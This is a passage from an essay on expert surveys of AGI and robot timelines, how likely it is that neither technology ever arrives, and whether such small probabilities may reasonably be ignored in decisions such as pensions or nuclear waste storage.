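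Other polls show how much the results depend on who answers. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Five years later, almost 90% of 60 participants at an AGI conference expected AGI before 2100, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Opinion may have shifted a little, but people who attend such a conference are unlikely to think AGI impossible. The 2006 question also set a demanding standard, and some participants may have taken "every other aspect" to include emotions.

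In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, 7.5% chose 10–25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The "never" answers don't necessarily rule out AGI, because a fellow who expected machines to equal people but never greatly surpass them would also have answered "never".

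Etzioni also didn't ask for probabilities. A fellow who gave "never" a 40% chance and each of two later periods 30% could reasonably have ticked "never" while thinking that superintelligence would probably arrive. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell criticised the poll's design in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. According to FHI, the Oxford institute where Dafoe was a research associate, they found its results similar to Müller and Bostrom's. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, a category with no end date.

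### One survey, two dates

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two very different dates from it. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group answered the same question about every occupation, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

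An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The occupations group may have had harder cases in mind. Before giving a date for all occupations, its members considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last machines could do.

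The instructions also differed, because only the tasks group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This assumption excludes extinction, the collapse of civilisation and perhaps a lasting ban, so a respondent could be certain of automation in the tasks question and still think there was some chance of "never". The assumption probably explains little of the 69-year gap, though, because the occupations group would have had to expect disasters that delayed automation by decades.

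The question format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. On the tasks question, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

The survey had no "never" option, but people could type the word, and the researchers recorded it as 100,000,000 years. Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives average answers that can be used to estimate how many people did. For a 50% chance of automating every task, the average was 1,310 years. A single "never" among the roughly 850 people asked would have raised it above 100,000 years, so nobody seems to have typed it. For a 90% chance, the average was 457,000 years, which implies that about four people, or 0.5%, typed "never". For a 90% chance of automating every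 occupation, the average was about a million years, which implies that roughly 1% did.

These shares are far below the 16.5% who ticked the "never" box in Müller and Bostrom's survey. A decade of progress in AI may explain part of the difference, but the question format may also contribute, because people who have to enter a number of years usually will, even if they have doubts.

The analysis also excludes "never" as a possible outcome. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. Each curve eventually approaches 100%, so the average does too, however sceptical the respondents were.

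### What the later dates suggest

The survey does contain some indirect evidence about lasting doubt. By Adamczewski's calculation, the original method gives an 80% chance of automating every task by 2110 and every occupation by 2843. If the probability that something is still missing falls from $S_1$ to $S_2$ over $n$ years, its average yearly chance of arrival is

$$1 - \left(\frac{S_2}{S_1}\right)^{1/n}$$

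| Question | Period | Still missing at start and end | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2023–2047 | 100% and 50% | 2.8% |
| Every task | 2047–2110 | 50% and 20% | 1.4% |
| Every occupation | 2023–2116 | 100% and 50% | 0.7% |
| Every occupation | 2116–2843 | 50% and 20% | 0.13% |

The yearly chance falls in both cases, as "never" would require, but it could do so even if no individual expects it to fall. Averaging confident people with doubtful people produces a falling chance, because the doubters account for most of the probability that remains in later years.

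Adamczewski found such a split over occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the chance of full automation near zero and another put it near 100%. A majority were nearly certain it would happen by 2500, but a significant minority weren't. Some of that minority may think it will never happen, although their figures for 2500 come from curves fitted to answers about much earlier dates.

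*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who choose a career in AI may also be unusually optimistic about it. AI Impacts tried to limit bias by paying respondents and keeping its invitation vague, and 15% of the people it reached replied. But these measures can't bring in people who stayed out of the field because they thought its goal was hopeless. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a newer round from 2024, with results still listed as "coming soon" in October 2025.

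### The claim that 99% expect AGI

Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) charts complete answers from 356 experts in the 2022 survey round. It reports that 90% gave a date for human-level AI within 100 years, while "a few" thought it would never exist. This doesn't support some writers' claim that 99% of AI researchers in that round thought AGI was only a matter of time. The only 99% in the article's text is a share of human tasks, from the definition in a different survey.

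Someone may have estimated the 99% from the chart, since 1% of 356 is about four people. Even if the count is right, it doesn't support "only a matter of time", which means something close to certainty. The chart shows when each expert thought the chance would reach 50%, so even a person who expects it to reach 60% and stay there forever would have a date on it. AI Impacts also replaced each "never" typed by respondents to that round with the latest year anyone else had given, so some sceptics don't show up in the processed answers.

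### Doubts about current methods

Sceptics also often cite a 2025 AAAI survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is a judgement about one method, so the 76% would include anyone who expects AGI to need a new idea and expects researchers to find it by 2040. Respondents were also judging the approaches of early 2025, and AI companies have changed their methods since.

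Other answers suggest that many respondents took AGI seriously. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. This is only weak evidence that they expected AGI, because people can favour rules for things they think unlikely.

Some researchers leave "never" open. The computer scientist Kristian Kersting told Fortune (2025) that it would take computers "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence. His wording is compatible with either a 5% or a 60% chance of "never".

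### Recent forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 to answer monthly questions. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cancer cures independently. The average expert gave a 28% chance of a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

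These figures may not be probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

The panel's longer forecasts go to 2040, by which time the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century". One of these forecasts, on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, has already been settled. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave this at least an 81% chance, and the most pessimistic quarter gave it at most 30%. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. This is only one forecast, in an area that suits machines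 unusually well, but it is a reason not to treat experts' doubts as a reliable upper limit on progress.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has a question on general AI that also requires the system to assemble a model car. The median forecast moved from 2058 in March 2022 to 2040 that July, and was 2031 in January 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. A commenter on Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* objected that either a system without general intelligence could meet all the conditions, or the wording was too ambiguous for anyone ever to settle the question, which would then stay open even if AGI arrived.

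AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Its forecasters chose to take part, and the survey's organisers call these timelines fairly aggressive.

| Forecast | Last date reported | Probability left after it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | 2110 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2843 | 20% |
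| Expert panel, "rapid" progress | 2030 | 77%, if the answers are probabilities |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2031 | 50% |
| AI Futures Project, every cognitive task | 2030 | 50% |

The last column combines "later" with "never", and none of these forecasts separates them. Neither does the 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043, since the remaining 99.6% covers both.

### Robots and "neither"

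In 2023, AI Impacts asked about several physical tasks. For each one, respondents estimated when a leading laboratory could build a suitable system within a year if it chose to. They expected robots to reach that point within about ten years for folding laundry and for beating people in a 5 km race on two legs, but later for wiring a house. A separate machine could pass each test, so passing them all wouldn't require one humanoid that could do an adult's ordinary work.

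No survey seems to have asked how likely it is that neither AGI nor capable humanoid robots will ever arrive. The closest questions combine mental and physical abilities. "Every task" and "every occupation" include plumbing and surgery, and the Metaculus question includes the model car. The answer to such a question is "never" if machines permanently lack either kind of ability, whereas "neither" requires both technologies to fail.

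That can make a large difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AGI has a 10% chance of never arriving, capable humanoids have a 20% chance, and the chance that both fail is 6%. The chance that at least one fails is then

$$10\% + 20\% - 6\% = 24\%$$

A forecaster with these beliefs should give "never" a 24% chance on a question that requires both technologies, four times the chance of "neither". Timothy B. Lee's estimate of 10 or 20% for self-sufficient AI is hard to use for the same reason: a world with AGI but no good robot hands would still count as a failure.

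## When the chance of neither may be treated as negligible

Many people who follow AI would call "neither" unlikely. Calling it negligible goes further, because it means leaving the possibility out of a decision. Whether that is reasonable depends on the decision and on how far anyone can trust an estimate of a very small probability.

### Why the probability shouldn't be zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which describes how to revise a probability after new evidence. If $N$ is "neither" and $E$ is the evidence, then

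$$P(N \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(E \mid N)\,P(N) + P(E \mid \neg N)\,(1 - P(N))}$$

If $P(N)$ starts at zero, the top of the fraction is zero whatever the evidence is, so the answer stays at zero for ever.

Suppose Ana gives "neither" a probability of 0.1% and Ben gives it zero. Both think that otherwise at least one of the technologies will arrive, with a 1% chance each year until it does. If neither has arrived after 300 years, Ana's probability rises to about 2%, and after 1,000 years to about 96%. Ben's is still zero, so he has to attribute the thousand years of failure to bad luck that had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of happening. Similarly, a sceptic who is certain that AGI is impossible would have to believe there was a trick, whatever a machine did.

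Cromwell's rule allows the probability of "neither" to be too small to worry about. Lindley thought people should leave some probability for the moon being made of green cheese, but he was happy for it to be one in a million. The rule also allows the product formula from the case for eventual arrival, which correctly gives "never" a probability of exactly zero if the yearly chance is constant, though nobody can be certain that it is.

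### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation of a very small probability depends on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of an event only if the argument is sound. The full probability has to include the case where it isn't:

$$p = p_1 s + p_2 (1 - s)$$

Here $p$ is the full probability of the event, $s$ is the chance that the argument is sound, $p_1$ is the chance of the event if it is sound, and $p_2$ is the chance if it isn't.

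Suppose someone has an argument that at least one of the two technologies will eventually arrive. If it is sound, "neither" has a chance of 0.1%. If it is unsound, the chance is 10%, since a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. With 95% confidence in the argument, the total is

$$0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 \approx 0.006$$

That is 0.6%, six times the figure the argument gives, and about 84% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the argument until it gave one in a billion would lower the total only to 0.5%. Other inputs give quite different answers:

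| Confidence in the argument | 2% chance of neither if it is unsound | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 10% |

The chance of "neither" if the argument is unsound is the hardest input to estimate, because we must judge it assuming that our best reasoning has failed. Ord and colleagues face the same difficulty with their main example, the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth.

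A 5% chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. In a random sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Most of those errors were probably harmless, but an argument about the future of technology is much harder to check than a table of results.

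Before the RHIC collider in New York State started up, physicists put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times their estimate. They had in fact made a mistake by treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, when only people on surviving planets can make that observation. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so the conclusion still held. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, and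 argues that the chance of that estimate being wrong is far higher than $10^{-40}$.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The argument that AGI or capable robots will eventually arrive rests on the theory that physics allows such machines, which is well supported, at least for AGI. The calculation is short, and the weak part is the model, which assumes that the yearly chance of arrival won't shrink too fast. Someone who is 99% sure of the theory, 96% sure of the model given the theory, and has checked the arithmetic can be about 95% sure that the argument is sound.

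If an estimate close to zero is mistaken, the true probability could be lower, but there is much more room for it to be higher. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that a flaw in an argument should move people back towards what they believed before they heard it. The essay makes an exception for lotteries. The owner of one ticket in a billion can reasonably put the chance of winning at one in a billion, because a rigged draw is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other. "Neither" isn't one of a billion similar possibilities, so a probability that low would need extremely strong evidence.

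Independent arguments for eventual arrival reduce the chance of "neither". If brain emulation and machine learning each supported eventual arrival, with an independent 5% chance of error, both arguments would fail only 0.25% of the time, and the total chance of "neither" would drop to about 0.12%. But the arguments aren't independent, because both assume that people survive and keep trying. If that assumption has a 2% chance of being false, and "neither" has a 10% chance when it is, this adds 0.2% to the total, and finding more routes to AGI wouldn't reduce it.

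The formula weakens claims of impossibility just as much. Van Rooij and colleagues called human-like AI in the next few decades astronomically unlikely, but Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof. The LessWrong essay has a more extreme case, in which a creationist calculated odds of $10^{4{,}478{,}296}$ to one that God created the living cell. The arithmetic may well be right, but it describes proteins coming together purely by chance, which isn't how evolution works.

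### What repeated disappointment should do

People have been expecting AI and useful robots for a long time, and it isn't obvious whether each disappointment should make them less hopeful or more. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies this question using a search that may be hopeless from the start. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put a letter in a desk, in which case it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. Otherwise it is somewhere else. You open the drawers one at a time.

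The easiest way to solve the problem is to imagine two extra drawers that are locked and stand for "somewhere else". That makes ten equally likely places. After $i$ empty drawers, $10 - i$ places remain, and you can open $8 - i$ of them. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives the resulting formula for the chance that the letter is in the desk, and the chance for the next drawer follows from the same count:

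$$P(\text{desk}) = \frac{8-i}{10-i}, \qquad P(\text{next drawer}) = \frac{1}{10-i}$$

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer | Letter is nowhere in the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 67% |

The searcher should become less confident that the desk contains what they're looking for, but more confident that the next drawer does. Most people find this hard. None of the 61 students in the first experiment gave a correct set of numbers, and only 12 realised that one probability falls while the other rises. Many insisted that the 80% couldn't change, as if it were a fixed property of the desk. When Falk and colleagues drew the two locked drawers for another group, a third of that group got the numbers right.

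With this desk, each failure raises the chance for the next drawer only because there are eight drawers and each failure rules one out. In AI research, nobody knows how many approaches to AGI exist, and researchers keep inventing new ones. They also return to old ones, as they did with neural networks. The desk example therefore doesn't show that decades of failure in AI research make both "never" and success next year more likely.

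Falk and colleagues describe a variant that fits better, in which an absent-minded professor forgets which drawers she has already searched. If the letter is in the desk, each attempt has a one in eight chance of finding it. After seven failures, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 61%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. A technology follows this pattern if it may be impossible but, if possible, has the same chance of arriving each year. So a long wait is not a reason to think AGI is close, unless people have been using up a limited list of options.

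The online edition of the chapter by Falk and colleagues quotes a 2012 calculation by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who counted 56 years without AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956. The probability of waiting that long would be 0.3% if the yearly chance of AI were 10%, 57% if it were 1%, and almost 100% if it were one in a million. So the wait was little help in telling a technology expected in about a century from one expected in a million years.

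Missed forecasts are weaker evidence still, because people can make a forecast without opening a drawer.

The desk problem also leaves out partial success, which has become the most important evidence about AI. Suppose that after seven empty drawers, when the odds are 2 to 1 that the letter isn't in the desk, you find its envelope. If you were five times more likely to find the envelope if the letter is in the desk than if it isn't, the odds that the letter isn't there become 2 to 5, and the chance falls from 67% to 29%.

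The partial successes of 2026 should move sceptics by different amounts, depending on why they expected failure. Proofs of famous open problems are very surprising to someone who thought machines could only repeat their training data, but less so to someone who always expected excellent tools that never become general. The rapid rise in scores on freelance projects is harder for the second sceptic to explain. The robot that finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes counts against the idea that robots can't leave the laboratory, but does little to reassure anyone worried that robot hands wear out. Technical progress eases worries about extinction or a ban only by shortening the time in which those could happen first.

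### Failed predictions on both sides

Both optimists and sceptics like to quote old predictions that went wrong. In the early 1900s the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would let people fly long distances. The Wright brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. In a 1933 speech Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

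Sceptics most like to cite Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Taken literally, that means both AGI and capable robots by 1985, but more than forty years after that deadline, robots still can't reliably do the laundry.

Rutherford and Simon made different kinds of mistakes. Rutherford reasoned from the methods he knew, and Szilard's idea relied on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before Rutherford's speech. In Rapaport's terms, Rutherford had grounds for an Epistemic Cannot and treated it as something stronger. Simon got the date wrong, which matters much less when the question is whether something will ever happen. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell had also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new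 theorem. Both predictions came true decades late. A computer beat the champion in 1997, and almost anyone should accept the proofs of 2026 as fulfilling the prediction about the theorem.

Such examples can't show how often experts are right when they call something impossible, because people pick the cases where the experts were wrong. They leave out correct judgements, such as the Paris Academy of Sciences' decision in 1775 to stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines. If experts confidently declared a hundred things impossible and were right about ninety, a book about the other ten would make their judgement look much worse than it was.

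Even an honest collector would struggle to remove another bias, which is that the settled cases will include too many broken "nevers" and too many missed deadlines. An inventor can refute a "never" at any time, but only a proof can confirm it, since there is always more time. A promise can fail only if it has a deadline, so promises that something will happen "eventually" don't appear among the failures. A fairer test would collect every prediction of a certain type from, say, the 1950s, without looking at the outcomes first, though many of the "nevers" would still be open.

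I would therefore not be surprised if confident verdicts of impossibility turned out to be more reliable than their reputation.

Newcomb and Rutherford still show how a good scientist's argument can fail, which is a reason not to be 100% confident in any argument about AGI, for or against.

### Whether to ignore small probabilities

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed that reasonable people should disregard any chance below one in 10,000. He noticed that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put the chance at about one in 10,000, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains. The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, replied that this calm comes from thoughtlessness. He asked whether we would feel easy if a public lottery were choosing someone to die and our name were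 on one of the 10,000 tickets.

Other writers have set the threshold much lower. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can reasonably differ.

Without a threshold for ignoring small probabilities, the standard theory of rational choice runs into a problem called Pascal's mugging. The theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the promised reward is big enough, the theory recommends handing over your wallet, even though the stranger is very unlikely to deliver. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever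 is at stake.

Critics have found several problems with this:

- Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in $8 \times 10^{67}$, yet one of those orders is certain to come up.
- People can split a large risk into small pieces. The chance of a disastrous pandemic starting in one particular hour of 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for every other hour, but ignoring them all would be mad.
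- A free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize comes out as no better than no ticket.
- Someone who treats a possibility as zero also stops caring whether its probability doubles, and will refuse every bet on it, as Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out.

Refusing to ignore small probabilities also leads to problems. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen describes a dying person with one happy year left. The devil offers a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. The next offer is a hundred years at very slightly worse odds, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is below one in $10^{21}$. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has an unattractive implication here. It implies that we should sometimes turn down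 an enormous gain because of a minute extra risk, that the dying person should accept the devil's whole series of trades, or that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

A more modest defence, from Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, is that evidence is usually too coarse to give definite probabilities to very improbable outcomes, which is sometimes a good reason to round them to zero. Rounding seems sensible for the stranger's promise, where the evidence can't distinguish a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

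This debate matters less for "neither" because the probabilities aren't small enough to fall below the proposed thresholds. The 0.6% in the earlier example is 60 times Buffon's threshold and over ten trillion times Monton's. To get below even Buffon's, someone who gives "neither" a 10% chance if their argument is unsound would have to be more than 99.9% confident that it is sound. The problem of splitting also applies, because "neither" could come about through an asteroid, a ban, a shrinking population or a missing idea. Anyone who dismisses each of these separately may be dismissing a combined probability that is too large to ignore.

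### Choices that "neither" would and wouldn't change

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. A simple version of the rule compares the cost $c$ of a precaution with the loss $D$ that it would prevent. If the loss would happen only when neither technology ever arrives, the precaution is worth its cost when

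$$P(\text{neither}) > \frac{c}{D}$$

For many decisions there is no such loss. If a hospital buys diagnostic software that already works, it will get the same benefit whether or not AGI ever arrives. The same is true of a government that tests whether today's AI models can break into computers. Both can ignore the chance of "neither", even if they put it at 20%.

A pension is different. Suppose a 35-year-old is considering not saving for retirement because she expects machines to make everyone rich. If neither technology ever arrives, she will need the money. If having no pension would be 20 times as bad for her as the sacrifice of saving for one, she should save when the chance of needing it is more than 5%. A 0.6% chance of "neither" isn't enough by itself. But even with a steady 5% chance of arrival each year, there is a 19% chance that the technology will still be missing when she retires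 at 67, and its arrival might not make her rich. She should therefore save, mainly because the technology may arrive after she retires.

Choosing a career is similar. Someone deciding whether to train as an electrician needs to know what robots will be able to do over the next forty years or so. For that decision, a robot that arrives in 2150 is no different from one that never arrives.

The difference between "late" and "never" matters for plans that rely on the technology arriving some day. Suppose a government can bury its nuclear waste permanently for $10 billion, or leave it in a cheap surface store on the assumption that capable machines will eventually deal with it. If those machines never arrive, and later generations can't deal with the waste themselves, leaks will cause $2 trillion of damage. Burial is worthwhile if the chance of "neither" is above 0.5%. The cheap store therefore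 looks better at the argument's own estimate of 0.1%, but burial looks better at 0.6%, the estimate that allows for mistakes in the argument.

Even then, the government should ask why neither technology would arrive. If humanity had died out, the waste would harm nobody, so that part of the probability doesn't count towards this decision. If extinction accounted for half of the 0.6%, the relevant chance would be 0.3%, and the cheap store would be the better choice again.
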